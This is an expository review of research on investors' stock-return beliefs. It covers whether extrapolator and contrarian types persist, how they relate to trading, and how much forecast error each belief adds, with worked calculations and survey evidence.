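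Only the first two explanations are well supported as sources of contrarians, and the law of small numbers has the better record in experiments. It also fits the RAND panel, where mean reverters responded almost entirely to the latest month, as people would if they expected short runs to balance out. However, contrarians were far more common in the coin experiments than in the surveys. Rapoport and Budescu, who ran the experiments, judged that about 70% of participants switched too often and 15% too rarely, while in most surveys only about a fifth of people expect the market to reverse. Many people who think a coin is due to change may believe that the market can have good spells.

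Both explanations also imply that a person can change type while their beliefs about regimes or luck stay the same. Such an investor will be a contrarian early in a rising market and an extrapolator later in it.

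## Checking whether a person's type lasts

People who believe that short runs balance out can expect a reversal this year and a continuation next year without changing their minds about how the market works. A type measured in one interview may therefore be out of date by the next, and may not predict what the person will later forecast or buy.

The claim that types last can mean that people keep the same usual level of optimism, that they keep responding to past returns in the same way, or that a response measured in one setting, such as a laboratory, also appears in another, such as a brokerage account. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Suppose someone with a b of 0.3 forecasts 12% after an average year, about 15% after a 20% gain and 3% after a 20% loss. Two years later they still forecast 12% after an average year, but 9% after a 20% gain and 21% after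 a 20% loss. This person is as optimistic as before but has changed from an extrapolator to a contrarian.

### The usual level of optimism

In two Michigan survey interviews six months apart, 3,885 people estimated the chance that a share fund would gain value. Dominitz and Manski found that 42.5% gave answers no more than 10 points apart, including 18.4% who gave the same answer both times. Of those who first put the chance below 50%, 21.6% later put it above 50%, and 17.7% of those who started above 50% later put it below.

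About 22% of the second answers were exactly 50, and the other 78% were above or below it. If people's second answers were unrelated to their first, the two crossing rates would average 39%. They averaged about 20%, so people changed sides about half as often as they would have by chance. This is evidence of stability, but more than half of people still moved their answers by over 10 points in six months.

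The RAND panel interviewed people many more times. The standard deviations reported earlier, 15.5 points for one member's answers over time and 17.8 points for the differences between members' averages, imply a correlation between two answers from the same person. It is roughly the variance between people divided by the total variance:

17.8² / (17.8² + 15.5²) = 0.57

So a little over half of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people.

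The longest recent evidence comes from clients of the fund company Vanguard, who have answered a survey about every two months since February 2017. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025), in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, report that forecasts differ far more between investors in any one round than the average forecast changes over time. This could happen if each investor's view swung wildly, or if the same investors were always optimistic or pessimistic. The researchers tested this by measuring how much of the disagreement could be explained by a constant for each investor, called a fixed effect. They concluded that most of the disagreement is lasting.

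Age, gender, wealth and other personal characteristics explained only 2 to 7% of the differences between the constants, depending on the survey question, so a researcher has to ask investors for their usual level rather than guess it from such facts. In a study of institutional investors by Dahlquist and Ibert, which Giglio and colleagues summarize, constants for each manager also accounted for most of the variation in return expectations (78%). Part of that figure may reflect the firms' official views, since the data came from reports they published on their websites.

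Some of the movement in people's answers is error, and the Vanguard data allow a rough estimate of how much. Giglio and colleagues compared investors' forecasts with their portfolios and found that an extra percentage point of expected return was associated with 0.69 percentage points more in shares. The figure rose to 1.10 when they corrected for measurement error using two noisy measures of the same belief. Random error in a measure shrinks its estimated effect by the share of the measure's variance that is error, so the ratio 0.69/1.10 implies that about 62% of the variation in forecasts was genuine.

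That 62% is close to the 57% from the RAND panel, where people's answers were months or years apart. If the two surveys were equally noisy, the similar figures would imply that people's underlying optimism hardly changed over the years. But the surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

Sias, Starks and Turtle (2024), in *Long-term Beliefs and Financial Choices*, seem to reach a different conclusion using the RAND panel itself. They describe a forecast as a lasting belief plus a temporary signal. In their example, someone thinks shares usually return 5% a year but expects 7% next year because of current conditions. Forecasts for the next decade should mostly reflect the lasting belief, because it applies in all ten years while the temporary signals partly cancel out.

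The model predicts how widely people's forecasts should differ at each horizon:

- If people differ only in their lasting beliefs, the spread of ten-year forecasts is 10 times the spread of one-year forecasts.
- If they differ only in their signals, and each year's signal is independent, it is √10, or about 3.2 times as wide.

If forecasts differed only because of lasting beliefs, the ten-year spread would be 10 times the one-year spread. The researchers found that one-year forecasts were spread 3.7 times as widely as lasting beliefs alone would imply, so the ten-year spread was only 2.7 times the one-year spread (10/3.7). Even if signals affect only the coming year, lasting beliefs account for at most about 6% of the variance in one-year forecasts in the model.

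This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.57 between one person's answers in the same panel. One likely reason is that a view treated as temporary in the model may recur in every round. Someone who is always pessimistic about the coming year and always optimistic about the decade has two lasting beliefs, but in a single round they look like a person with a bad signal. The questions may also have failed to capture differences in ten-year forecasts. Their top threshold was a gain of 20%, which is less than 2% a year over a decade, so people who expected shares to rise by half and people who expected them to triple could give nearly the same answers.

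Personal characteristics explained 11% of the variation in ten-year forecasts and 2% in one-year forecasts. So the ten-year question probably better reflects the part of someone's outlook that comes from their education, income and background. A researcher who wants to know a person's usual level should ask both questions.

### The response to past returns

Dominitz and Manski assumed that each person's type is stable. They therefore required people interviewed twice to match a type in both interviews, which is why their upper bounds fell so far for this group. They considered letting a person's type vary from one question to the next, but thought this idea was much weaker and much less useful. The repeat interviews in their working paper support the assumption of stable types only indirectly, because people who hardly change their answers may just have a stable level of optimism.

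The Dutch panel gives more direct evidence. The simplified model described earlier gave each person one type, but in the full model, Heiss and colleagues let the share of each type change from wave to wave. More people expected mean-reversion in 2010, and more expected persistence in 2012, before the shares moved back. If types were fixed, the shares in a stable panel would have stayed about the same.

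The model also gives each person lasting tendencies towards mean-reversion and persistence, both measured relative to the random-walk type. The two tendencies had a correlation of about 0.98 across people, so someone who is unusually likely to expect a reversal is also unusually likely to expect a continuation. This is surprising because one would expect a committed contrarian to extrapolate rarely.

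Suppose, for example, that the two tendencies are perfectly correlated, and that some people have half the average odds of being either reacting type instead of a random-walk type, while others have twice the average.

| Person | Random-walk | Mean-reversion | Persistence | Persistence as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts less than most | 75% | 12% | 13% | 53% |
| Average | 60% | 19% | 21% | 53% |
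| Reacts more than most | 43% | 27% | 30% | 53% |

These people differ widely in how often they react to past returns, but each has a 53% chance of extrapolating when they react. A researcher who saw someone extrapolate in 2012 would learn that they are likely to react again in 2014, but almost nothing about whether they would extrapolate again.

A correlation of 0.98 leaves some room for lasting differences in direction. If both tendencies vary equally across people, the gap between them varies only a fifth as much as either one does. So if the model is right, people mainly keep a habit of reacting to recent returns, and the direction of that reaction depends mostly on the moment. Labels such as "extrapolator" and "contrarian" would then describe a person's forecast in a particular year more than a lasting trait.

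This conclusion fits the psychology in the previous section. A person who sees patterns in random results will react to returns throughout their life, while someone who thinks each year's return is independent of the last will not. Whether the pattern-seeker expects a reversal or a continuation depends on how long the latest run has been. Because everyone sees the same market, pattern-seekers should tend to switch between these expectations at the same time, which could explain the shifts in 2010 and 2012.

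Erratic answering is another possible explanation. Someone who answers erratically will sometimes give answers far above their usual level and sometimes far below it, so the model will label them a persistence type in one wave and a mean-reversion type in another. Some people may answer this way habitually, which would produce a high correlation between the two tendencies even among people who pay no attention to returns. The signs of carelessness among the RAND panel's extrapolators and mean reverters fit this explanation.

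The shares of each type could also have changed because pessimists are hard to tell from contrarians. Stock prices recovered in 2009 and fell during the euro crisis in 2011, so a household that was pessimistic throughout would look like a mean-reversion type after the recovery and a persistence type after the fall.

An estimate as close to 1 as 0.98 can also mean that the data barely distinguish the two tendencies. The Dutch panel answered these questions only about every two years, and some people joined late or left early. The result is a good reason to doubt that direction is a fixed trait, but it doesn't prove that it is random.

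The Vanguard survey shows how a person's level of optimism can be confused with how they respond to returns. After the crash of March 2020, the investors who had been most optimistic just before it lowered their forecasts the most and sold the most shares, while the most pessimistic mostly left their portfolios alone. Someone who studied only those months would label the optimists as extrapolators and the pessimists as random-walk types. Some of the drop in the optimists' forecasts would have happened without a crash, because people whose last answer was unusually high by accident tend to give a lower one next time. This doesn't explain the sales as easily, although optimists also had more shares to sell.

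The time between interviews may affect contrarians and extrapolators differently. Atmaz and colleagues found that contrarians' expectations were less persistent. If contrarians abandon their view within a few months, interviews a year apart will miss many of them. Contrarians would then look less consistent than extrapolators, even if each one reacts the same way every time the market moves.

### How noise hides a lasting type

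Carelessness can make stable types look unstable. Suppose nobody ever changes type, and each interview has a 70% chance of identifying a person's type correctly and a 15% chance of giving them each of the two wrong labels. The chance that someone gets the same label twice is

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

Only about 54% of people get the same label in both interviews. If the labels were always accurate, this would mean that nearly half of the public had changed type.

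| Chance that one interview is right | Share with the same label twice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

Random labels would agree 33% of the time, so an agreement rate of 38% could come from permanent types that the survey measures badly. Single survey answers are so unreliable that 70% is probably too high for most methods in this field.

Researchers can separate noise from real changes in type by varying the time between interviews. Carelessness lowers agreement by the same amount whether the interviews are a day or two years apart, while real changes accumulate. The table compares two populations in which each interview identifies a person's type correctly 70% of the time. Nobody changes type in one population, while in the other a fifth of people change every six months and are equally likely to move to either of the other two types.

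| Time between interviews | Same label, nobody changes | Same label, a fifth change every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 54% | 54% |
| Six months | 54% | 47% |
| One year | 54% | 43% |
| Two years | 54% | 38% |

A single six-month gap, as in the Michigan survey, isn't enough to distinguish the second population from one with permanent types and slightly less accurate interviews. The RAND panel has enough rounds to compare different gaps, but the clustering method put each person in one group for the whole period, so its results can't show whether types last.

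The calculation also assumes that labeling errors are independent, and some aren't. A pessimist looks like a mean-reversion type after a good year, and gets the same wrong label again if the next year is also good. High agreement between interviews during a long boom can therefore reflect stable optimism or pessimism rather than a stable response to returns. Repeat interviews can show how a person responds to returns only if the market did well before one interview and badly before another.

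### From the laboratory to the brokerage account

A person's response may last over time but appear only in the setting where it was measured. In the best test of this so far, Andersen and colleagues matched Danish investors' laboratory forecasts to their share trades. The investors forecast series for money, and the researchers calculated each person's forecast bias, which is positive for people who project recent values too far forward and negative for those who expect too much reversal.

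The final version of the study, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* accepted in January 2026, examines three kinds of decision, starting with which shares people buy. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, people whose bias was one standard deviation higher bought shares whose return over the previous year was about 3 percentage points higher. That is about half the 5.7 points reported in the abstract of an earlier version, which the Toulouse School of Economics (2023) posted for a seminar.

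Three points is a small difference, given that a single company's shares often rise or fall by 30% or more in a year. An extrapolator one standard deviation above the average and a contrarian one standard deviation below it would buy shares whose past returns differed by about 6 points. Noise in the laboratory measure makes the link look weaker than it is. If 60% of the variance in measured bias came from true bias, one standard deviation of true bias would correspond to a difference of 3/√0.6, or about 3.9 points.

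When people sold shares, the return over the past year mattered less than their own gain or loss since buying. Extrapolators were less likely to sell shares on which they had made a large gain, which would make sense if they expected the gains to continue. The subjects' bias, measured on artificial series, also helped explain how much money they moved into or out of shares when the whole market rose, with extrapolators adding more after strong returns.

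The researchers also checked whether people were consistent across decisions, using trades from 2013 to 2021. For each investor, they measured the share of purchases that were of stocks that had beaten the market over the previous year, and the share of sales made at a loss. Investors who more often bought recent winners also more often sold losers. This was true of the 417 laboratory subjects who had traded enough to be included and of 316,770 Danish investors in total. The larger sample makes the pattern very reliable, but the pattern alone can't show that beliefs are the cause. Someone following a rule like "cut your losses and buy strength" would trade the same way without forecasting anything.

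The laboratory measure rules out part of that explanation because it came from forecasts rather than trades. The nine years of trading records are also some evidence that the bias lasts. If people's bias changed direction every few months, a single measurement would have little relation to purchases over so long a period. However, the study reports only one bias per person, so it can't show directly that the bias stayed the same.

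Bias did not strongly predict when people traded. That fits the RAND panel, where Sias and colleagues found that typical owners of shares outside retirement accounts reported a new one-year or ten-year forecast in 94% of quarterly periods but changed the amount they held in shares in only 27%. A person's type may therefore help predict which shares they buy when they trade, but it does little to predict whether they will trade after a market rise. Similarly, Laudenbach and colleagues asked an online bank's customers a plain survey question about the autocorrelation of returns, and the answers predicted how the customers' trading responded to market movements.

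A person's response can also shrink or change direction when the setting changes. Barahona, Cassella and Jansen (2026), in *Do Teams Alleviate or Exacerbate the Extrapolation Bias in the Stock Market?*, compared the same American fund managers working alone and in teams, and found that teamwork reduced their own extrapolation by 75%. A manager with a coefficient of 0.2 when working alone would have one of about 0.05 in a team. Because the comparison follows the same people, differences in who joins a team can't easily explain the result. Testing managers individually would therefore greatly overstate how much a fund run by several of them extrapolates.

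The type of question people are asked can matter as much as the people they spend time with. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reacted too little to a signal when they judged the underlying state, and too much to the same signal when they forecast what would happen next. An investor who sees a fund do well for a quarter might raise their estimate of the manager's skill too little, but forecast too high a return for the next quarter. Researchers would then find underreaction if they asked about skill and overreaction if they asked about returns, even in the same people on the same day.

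Responses also differ with the forecast horizon. *Long-Term Beliefs* (Sias, Starks and Turtle, 2023), an earlier paper from the same project, found that after low returns, members of the RAND panel became more pessimistic about the next year and more optimistic about the next ten. They therefore look like persistence types on a one-year question and mean-reversion types on a ten-year one. Sias, Starks and Turtle think most people may expect momentum in the short run and reversal in the long run, which is roughly what markets have done.

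In the Vanguard survey, the average ten-year return forecast held steady or rose a little during the 2020 crash, but it fell after the US tariff announcement of April 2025, when the one-year forecast dropped below zero for the first time. Giglio and colleagues suggest that investors saw the pandemic as temporary and the tariffs as a lasting change in policy. If so, people's response to a fall in prices depends on what they think caused it. Individual investors' one-year and ten-year forecasts had a correlation of only 0.31, so a person's optimism carries over only partly from one horizon to the other.

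### A study that could settle it

Ordinary surveys take too long to show whether a person's response to returns lasts, because each year adds only one yearly return. If a person's forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for reasons unrelated to returns, as in the RAND panel, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 18 points, then after ten yearly interviews the standard error of that person's b is about 5.5 / (18 × √10), or 0.10. Group coefficients in surveys range from 0.03 to 0.23, so ten years of data would not reliably distinguish most extrapolators from people who ignore returns.

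A better study would test the same people at the start and again after six months, one year and three years. In each session, participants would make two blocks of 20 forecasts from artificial return series, then forecast the actual market one year and ten years ahead. The series would be new each time but would have the same mix of good years, bad years and runs of different lengths. Otherwise, someone who expects short runs to reverse and long runs to continue would seem to change type only because the charts had changed.

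In laboratory experiments, the scatter in people's forecasts was about as large as the variation in the series, so the standard error of a person's b is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. For a block of 20 it is 0.22. If true coefficients differ across people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between the two blocks in one session will be

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.22²) = 0.65

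Perfectly stable types could produce a correlation of at most about 0.65. If blocks from sessions three years apart reach that level, people's responses haven't changed. If their correlation is 0.32, the true coefficients have a correlation of only about 0.5. With 1,000 participants, the standard error of these correlations would be around 0.03 at most, small enough to tell the two cases apart.

The same data could test the Dutch panel's result that people have a lasting tendency to react to returns but not a lasting direction. The size of a single estimated coefficient is a poor measure of that tendency, because careless people produce large coefficients by accident. Multiplying a person's coefficients from the two blocks solves this, since the product of independent errors averages zero. Someone with a true b of 0.5 or -0.5 has an average product of 0.25, while a careless person with a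 true b of zero has an average product of zero. If the products are stable across sessions but the signs of the coefficients aren't, the lasting trait is reacting to returns. If the signs are stable too, people are lasting extrapolators or contrarians.

Practice could change how people forecast, so a second group should do its first session after three years. Participants should also agree to share their brokerage records, and the researchers should test each session's coefficient only against trades made after that session. If the coefficient from the first session predicts purchases in the third year as well as the latest one does, a single measurement is enough. If only the latest coefficient predicts them, anyone who relies on a person's type would have to measure it again before each use.

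## Judging the forecasts each belief produces

If a person reacts to returns in the same way for years, the mistakes have time to add up. But yearly stock returns vary so much that even the best possible forecast misses, usually by a lot. The harm from a belief is the error it adds beyond that of the best possible forecast.

### The error each belief adds

Suppose yearly returns follow an AR(1) process with mean m, autocorrelation r and standard deviation s. After a return of x, someone forecasts m + b(x - m). The next return is m + r(x - m) + chance, so the forecast misses by

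error = (r - b)(x - m) + chance

The chance term has nothing to do with x, so the average squared error is the sum of the variances of the two parts. The variance of x - m is s². The variance of the chance term is s²(1 - r²), because last year's return accounts for a share r² of the variation and chance accounts for the rest. Adding them gives

average squared error = s²(r - b)² + s²(1 - r²) = s²(1 - 2br + b²)

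The square root of this is the typical error in percentage points. For the random-walk type, b is 0, so the typical error is s, whatever r is.

A forecast beats the random-walk forecast, which is the long-run average, only if b² is smaller than 2br. When r is positive, b has to lie between 0 and 2r. The best b is r, and a forecast with b = 2r only ties with the random-walk forecast, because it overshoots r by as much as the random-walk forecast undershoots it. A full persistence forecast (b = 1) therefore wins only when r is above 0.5. When r is negative, b has to lie between 2r and 0, so a mean-reversion forecast with b = -1 wins only when r is below -0.5.

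The table uses a volatility of 18%. Its last two columns show the two ends of the range consistent with 126 years of American returns.

| Forecaster | b | Typical error if r = 0 | If r = 0.17 | If r = -0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk type | 0 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Gallup's average investor | 0.09 | 18.1% | 17.8% | 18.4% |
| Dutch persistence type | 0.66 | 21.6% | 19.8% | 23.2% |
| Dutch mean-reversion type | -0.58 | 20.8% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
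| Full persistence | 1 | 25.5% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| Full mean-reversion | -1 | 25.5% | 27.5% | 23.2% |

Both Dutch types forecast less accurately than the long-run average, even at the end of the range that suits them best. Gallup's average investor might do slightly better or slightly worse than the long-run average. Nobody can improve on it much, though, because even someone who knew that r was exactly 0.17 and used it perfectly would still be off by 17.7%.

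Most of the extra error comes after extreme years. A b of 0.66 moves the forecast less than two points from the average after a 12% return, but almost 20 points after a 20% loss.

In any single year, the worse forecaster may be more accurate. If r is 0 and returns follow a bell curve, the Dutch persistence type comes closer to the actual return than the random-walk type in about 40% of years, and a full persistence forecast does so in about 35%. The difference in squared errors between the Dutch persistence type and the random-walk type would take roughly 45 years of forecasts to reach twice its standard error, so even a person who checked their record every year could extrapolate for a whole working life without clear evidence that it was a mistake.

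The formula also assumes that the person knows the long-run mean, always gives the same answer to the same return, and faces a constant autocorrelation. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the first is probably the least accurate.

### What the error costs in money

A bad forecast hurts an investor only if they act on it. Among Vanguard's investors, each extra percentage point of expected return went with 0.69 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. The Dutch persistence type's forecasts would have a standard deviation of 11.9 points over time, so if they followed that rule, the percentage they hold in shares would have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If they hold 60% in shares on average and the rest in a safe asset, and r is 0, they earn the same average return as someone who always holds 60%. The standard deviation of their portfolio's return rises from 10.8% to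 about 10.9%. Their forecasts are much worse than the random-walk type's, but acting on them makes their portfolio only slightly riskier.

People who move in and out of funds more drastically may lose more. *Chasing returns*, Powell's article for private investors, cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the average dollar in American funds earned 7% a year in the decade to the end of 2024, while the funds themselves returned 8.2%. Powell attributes the gap of 1.2 percentage points to buying after good runs and selling on bad news. But some of it has other causes, such as investing a fixed amount every month while the market rises, and the estimate doesn't show how much comes from extrapolation.

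### Being too optimistic or too pessimistic

If a person's forecasts are k points too high or too low on average, their average squared error rises by k². The table shows how much this matters for the groups in the RAND panel. It compares each group's average forecast with the Dow's historical return of 7.3%, assuming a volatility of 18% and no reaction to past returns. The second assumption makes very little difference, since even the group that von Gaudecker and Wogrolly call extrapolators had a b of only about 0.02.

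| Group | Average forecast | Points below 7.3% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticates | 4.7% | 2.6 | 18.2% |
| Ignorants | 2.8% | 4.5 | 18.6% |
| Extrapolators | 0.8% | 6.5 | 19.1% |
| Mean reverters | 0.3% | 7.0 | 19.3% |
| Pessimists | -5.6% | 12.9 | 22.1% |

The pessimists, who hardly react to the market, have a larger typical error than a Dutch persistence type with the right long-run average. In this panel, differences in accuracy come far more from forecasters' general optimism than from their response to returns. Erratic answers also add error. A typical member's forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.5 points over time, which on its own would raise an 18% error to 18.8%.

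Nobody can say exactly how optimistic a person should be. With 126 years of data and a volatility of 18%, the historical average return has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so it would be hard to prove that the sophisticates' forecast is too low, though easier to prove that the pessimists' forecast is.

A group's forecasts can also be right on average but wrong nearly all the time if its spells of optimism and pessimism cancel out, as they roughly did in the surveys that Adam and colleagues studied. Someone whose forecasts are 5 points too high in half of all years and 5 points too low in the other half has an average bias of zero but a typical error of 18.7%.

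### Averaging over types

The Dutch persistence and mean-reversion types make opposite mistakes in the same year, so their mistakes partly cancel in an average, which has a b of only about 0.05. If r is 0, a forecast with that b has a typical error of 18.02%, practically the same as the random-walk type's. The typical error among individual members is 19.4%. The two are linked by an exact rule:

average squared error of members = squared error of the average forecast + variance of forecasts across members

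For the Dutch types, the average squared error of individual forecasts is 374.5, which is the squared error of the average forecast (324.7) plus the variance of the forecasts (49.8). Averaging helps more when people disagree more, and a small group gets most of the gain. The average forecast of ten randomly chosen members would miss by 18.2%.

The accuracy of the average forecast depends on the mix of beliefs. If Gallup's investors are 60% extrapolators, 20% contrarians and 20% unbiased, and the first two groups react as strongly as the Dutch ones, the average b across all investors is 0.28 and their average forecast typically misses by 18.7%. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. The RAND panel's average forecast of 0.5% was nearly 7 points below the historical return, and the average forecast of a group that pessimistic has a typical error of 19.2%, however many members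 it has.

Extrapolation by the average respondent therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. Even with the largest survey estimate of b, 0.23, the squared error is only 5% higher than the random-walk type's. Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*, found bigger gaps between survey forecasts and those of a machine-learning program. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?*, the program's forecasts of one-year stock returns were 26 to 35% more predictive than those of individual investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters. Most of that advantage must come from something other than avoiding extrapolation. The program also tracks company fundamentals, credit risk and market sentiment. Bianchi and colleagues found that people's predictable mistakes were most common in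 turbulent markets, and the program was notably better than the surveys at predicting the negative returns of 2008 and 2022.

### Regressing errors on revisions

Scoring forecasts against outcomes takes decades. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions, which shows instead whether people revise their forecasts too much. If a person has used everything they know, their error comes only from later news. Their earlier revision can't predict that news, so the slope should be zero.

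The table shows the slope for an individual who forecasts an AR(1) series one and two periods ahead and treats its autocorrelation as b.

| Autocorrelation of the series | Person's b | Slope | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 | Reacts too little |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Reacts correctly |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | -0.27 | Reacts too much |
| 0 | 0.66 | -0.70 | Reacts too much, expecting continuation |
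| 0 | -0.58 | -0.75 | Reacts too much, expecting reversal |

The last two rows matter most for stock returns. When past returns contain no information, any reaction to them, in either direction, is an overreaction. A negative slope therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster is a contrarian or an extrapolator.

Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly ran this test on the RAND panel's monthly rounds, with 50,532 observations from 2,834 people. Measuring a true revision requires two forecasts of the same twelve months, but respondents always forecast the next twelve months, so the researchers treated last month's answer as a forecast of the twelve months starting now. This is reasonable if people expect the market to change by the same percentage over the coming month as over the month a year later.

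The slope was clearly negative for all five groups, at -0.50 for ignorants, -0.51 for mean reverters, -0.52 for pessimists, and -0.53 for both extrapolators and sophisticates. All five fail the test of rationality, and the usual interpretation is that they overreact. The slopes are almost identical because any forecasts unrelated to future returns produce a slope of -0.5, just as careless mistakes do when a series is pure noise.

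Suppose a person's forecasts have variance V, and each forecast has covariance C with the next. The revision is the difference between two forecasts, so its variance is 2V - 2C. The outcome is unrelated to the forecasts, so the error moves with the revision only through the latest forecast, and their covariance is -(V - C). The ratio of this covariance to the variance of the revision is -1/2 for any V and C, so an extrapolator, a contrarian and someone who answers at random all get -0.5. The test does show that the month-to-month movement in these forecasts had almost no predictive value, for the sophisticates as much as for anyone else.

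The slope for an average forecast can be positive even when the individual forecasters overreact. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to news while their consensus forecast underreacts. Suppose some news raises the best forecast by 10 points. Half of the forecasters hear it and raise their forecasts by 12, and the other half haven't heard it yet and don't change theirs. Everyone who reacted overshot by 2, so a test on individuals gives a slope of -0.17. But the average forecast rose by 6 instead of 10, so the same test on the average gives a slope of 0.67.

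The sign also depends on what people are forecasting. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao ran the test on stock analysts' forecasts and found underreaction for earnings and overreaction for capital spending. Frydman and Stillwagon found unstable slopes in inflation forecasts, which is another reason not to treat one estimate as a fixed trait of a forecaster.

For stock returns, regressing the actual return on the forecast is more informative. The slope is 1 if returns move one for one with forecasts and 0 if the forecasts are useless. For someone who forecasts m + b(x - m), the slope is r/b. With an r of 0.1, the Dutch persistence type has a slope of 0.15, so when their forecast is one point higher, the return is on average only 0.15 points higher. The mean-reversion type has a slope of -0.17, because its forecasts rise when returns are about to be slightly lower.

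### Nine sets of forecasts from 1956 to 2024

The longest comparison of this kind is in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations* (Thesmar and Verner, 2026). Thesmar and Verner built a new record of expected returns from the reports of Value Line, an independent stock research firm. Its analysts forecast each company's earnings and share price three to five years ahead. The forecast price, today's price and the expected dividends together imply a yearly return. For 1956 to 1989, Thesmar and Verner scanned the printed volumes and microfilm for the first quarter of each year, extracted the tables with text-recognition software, and checked them against accounting identities. They bought the later data from the firm. They then averaged the companies' expected returns, weighted by market value, to get one forecast for the whole market each year. The companies make up at least 80% of the value of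 American shares in most years after 1960.

Value Line was a little too optimistic. Powell reports that its implied forecast averaged about 13% a year, while returns averaged about 11%. But its forecasts were higher before good periods than before bad ones. In a version of the test using returns of the companies Value Line covered, each extra percentage point in the yearly forecast went with 0.5 points more return over the next year, 1.9 points more over four years and 3.6 points more over six. All three results are statistically significant, and the forecasts explain 6%, 17% and 30% of the variation in returns, respectively.

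When Value Line expects 16% a year instead of 13%, total returns over four years should be about 12 points higher, but they were only about 5.6 points higher, or roughly 1.9 points for each point of forecast. The true figure may be lower still, because Value Line's forecast falls when share prices jump, which pushes the estimate up in a sample of seventy years. The two corrections that Thesmar and Verner apply reduce it from 1.9 to between 1.3 and 1.8.

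Interest rates also explain some of the success. Both Value Line's forecasts and later share returns tended to be high when safe interest rates were high. After Thesmar and Verner subtracted the yield on government bonds from both, the slopes stayed positive but were statistically significant only over six years.

They applied the same test of returns above the bond yield to eight other series. The table also shows how each forecast responded to the previous year's return, after allowing for recent earnings growth.

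| Whose forecasts | Years | Change in forecast per extra point of last year's return | Did they predict returns above the bond yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Line | 69 | -0.115 | Over six years only |
| Stock analysts' price targets | 22 | -0.136 | No |
| Shiller's institutions | 36 | -0.084 | No |
| Livingston forecasters | 73 | -0.009 | No |
| Shiller's individuals | 27 | -0.003 | No |
| Professional forecasters, ten years ahead | 34 | 0.016 | No |
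| Finance chiefs, ten years ahead | 23 | 0.000 | Over six years only |
| Finance chiefs, one year ahead | 23 | 0.044 | No |
| Individuals, combined from several surveys | 36 | 0.053 | No |

The finance chiefs' success over six years is weak evidence because it rests on only 18 overlapping observations. It is also the only significant result among 48 estimates for the eight series, and chance alone would usually produce more. Powell summarizes the study as showing that only Value Line's forecasts reliably predicted returns. The 45-year calculation for the Dutch persistence type suggests that the two or three decades of data for several of the others are too few to show much about whether their forecasts predict returns. The Livingston forecasters are the fairest comparison with Value Line because their record is as long, and their slopes were close to zero at every horizon.

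The forecasts of individuals and of finance chiefs one year ahead rose most clearly with past returns, which agrees with Greenwood and Shleifer's finding of extrapolation. The individuals in Shiller's data hardly responded to past returns. So it is too simple to say that private investors extrapolate and professionals don't.

Contrarian forecasts were not always accurate either. Stock analysts lowered their forecasts after a good year at least as much as Value Line did, and their forecasts did not predict returns. Value Line's reaction was mild. With no adjustment for earnings, a year with returns 20 points higher lowered its forecast by about 1.8 points a year, whereas a Dutch mean-reversion type would have cut the next year's forecast by almost 12 points. Actual returns over the following four years were lower by about 0.8 points a year. Neither this fall nor its difference from the 1.8-point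 cut is statistically significant, which fits an r close to zero.

Value Line did better because its forecasts followed how expensive shares were. A common measure is the cyclically adjusted earnings yield, which is average earnings over the past ten years divided by the current price. When that yield rose by one point, as it does when the price falls from 25 to 20 times earnings, Value Line raised its forecast by 2.4 points a year, and later returns were 1.2 points a year higher. The analysts were right about the direction but predicted twice the actual effect. They overstated it by even more before 1988 and seem to have understated it afterward, although the later estimate is too noisy to be sure. According to Powell, most of Value Line's advantage disappears once the regression includes a measure of valuation. Someone who looked up the yield every January would have done about as well,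 so the forecasts show little special insight.

Thesmar and Verner explain the pattern with a model in which naive investors add a multiple μ of the last return to the rational forecast. If naive investors are a share α of the market, then

naive forecast = constant + (1 - α)μ × last return

sophisticated forecast = constant - αμ × last return

Because someone has to own every share, naive investors who want more after a good year bid up the price until sophisticated investors are willing to sell. The higher price means a lower future return, which the sophisticated investors correctly expect. With an α of 0.2 and a μ of 0.5, a 20-point gain raises the naive forecast by 8 points and lowers the sophisticated one by 2.

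In this model the average forecast, weighted by investors' share of the market, never changes, because the two reactions cancel exactly. Most surveys don't weight respondents by their holdings, so their averages can still rise after good years. The model also predicts more trading when the two groups disagree, and the gap between individuals' forecasts and Value Line's had a correlation of 0.56 with trading volume from 1987 to 2024. The link is much weaker for quarterly changes in beliefs, which explained at most 5.5% of the variation in volume.

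### Weekly rankings of individual stocks

Forecasters get feedback much faster when they predict which stocks will do best. Da, Huang and Jin (2020), in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, studied Forcerank, an online platform where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the next week. Most contests covered one industry, such as biotech or fast food. Participants earned points for accuracy and couldn't see one another's rankings. The study covers 1,396 contests between February 2016 and December 2017.

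Participants ranked recent winners higher, and a return from four weeks earlier had only about 9% of the influence of the latest week's. Losses affected the rankings more than gains did, and their influence lasted longer. Financial professionals extrapolated less than other participants and looked further back.

Stocks that the crowd ranked higher earned lower returns over the next week. Individual stocks tend to reverse slightly from one week to the next, and in the error formula a negative r means that any positive b produces larger errors than forecasting the average. But reversal can't be the whole explanation, because the result held after Da and colleagues controlled for each stock's returns over the past week, month and quarter. They also split each ranking into the part that past returns predicted and the part they didn't, and higher values of either part were followed by lower returns.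 So the crowd's opinions were also bad guides where they didn't reflect past returns, for reasons that extrapolation doesn't explain.

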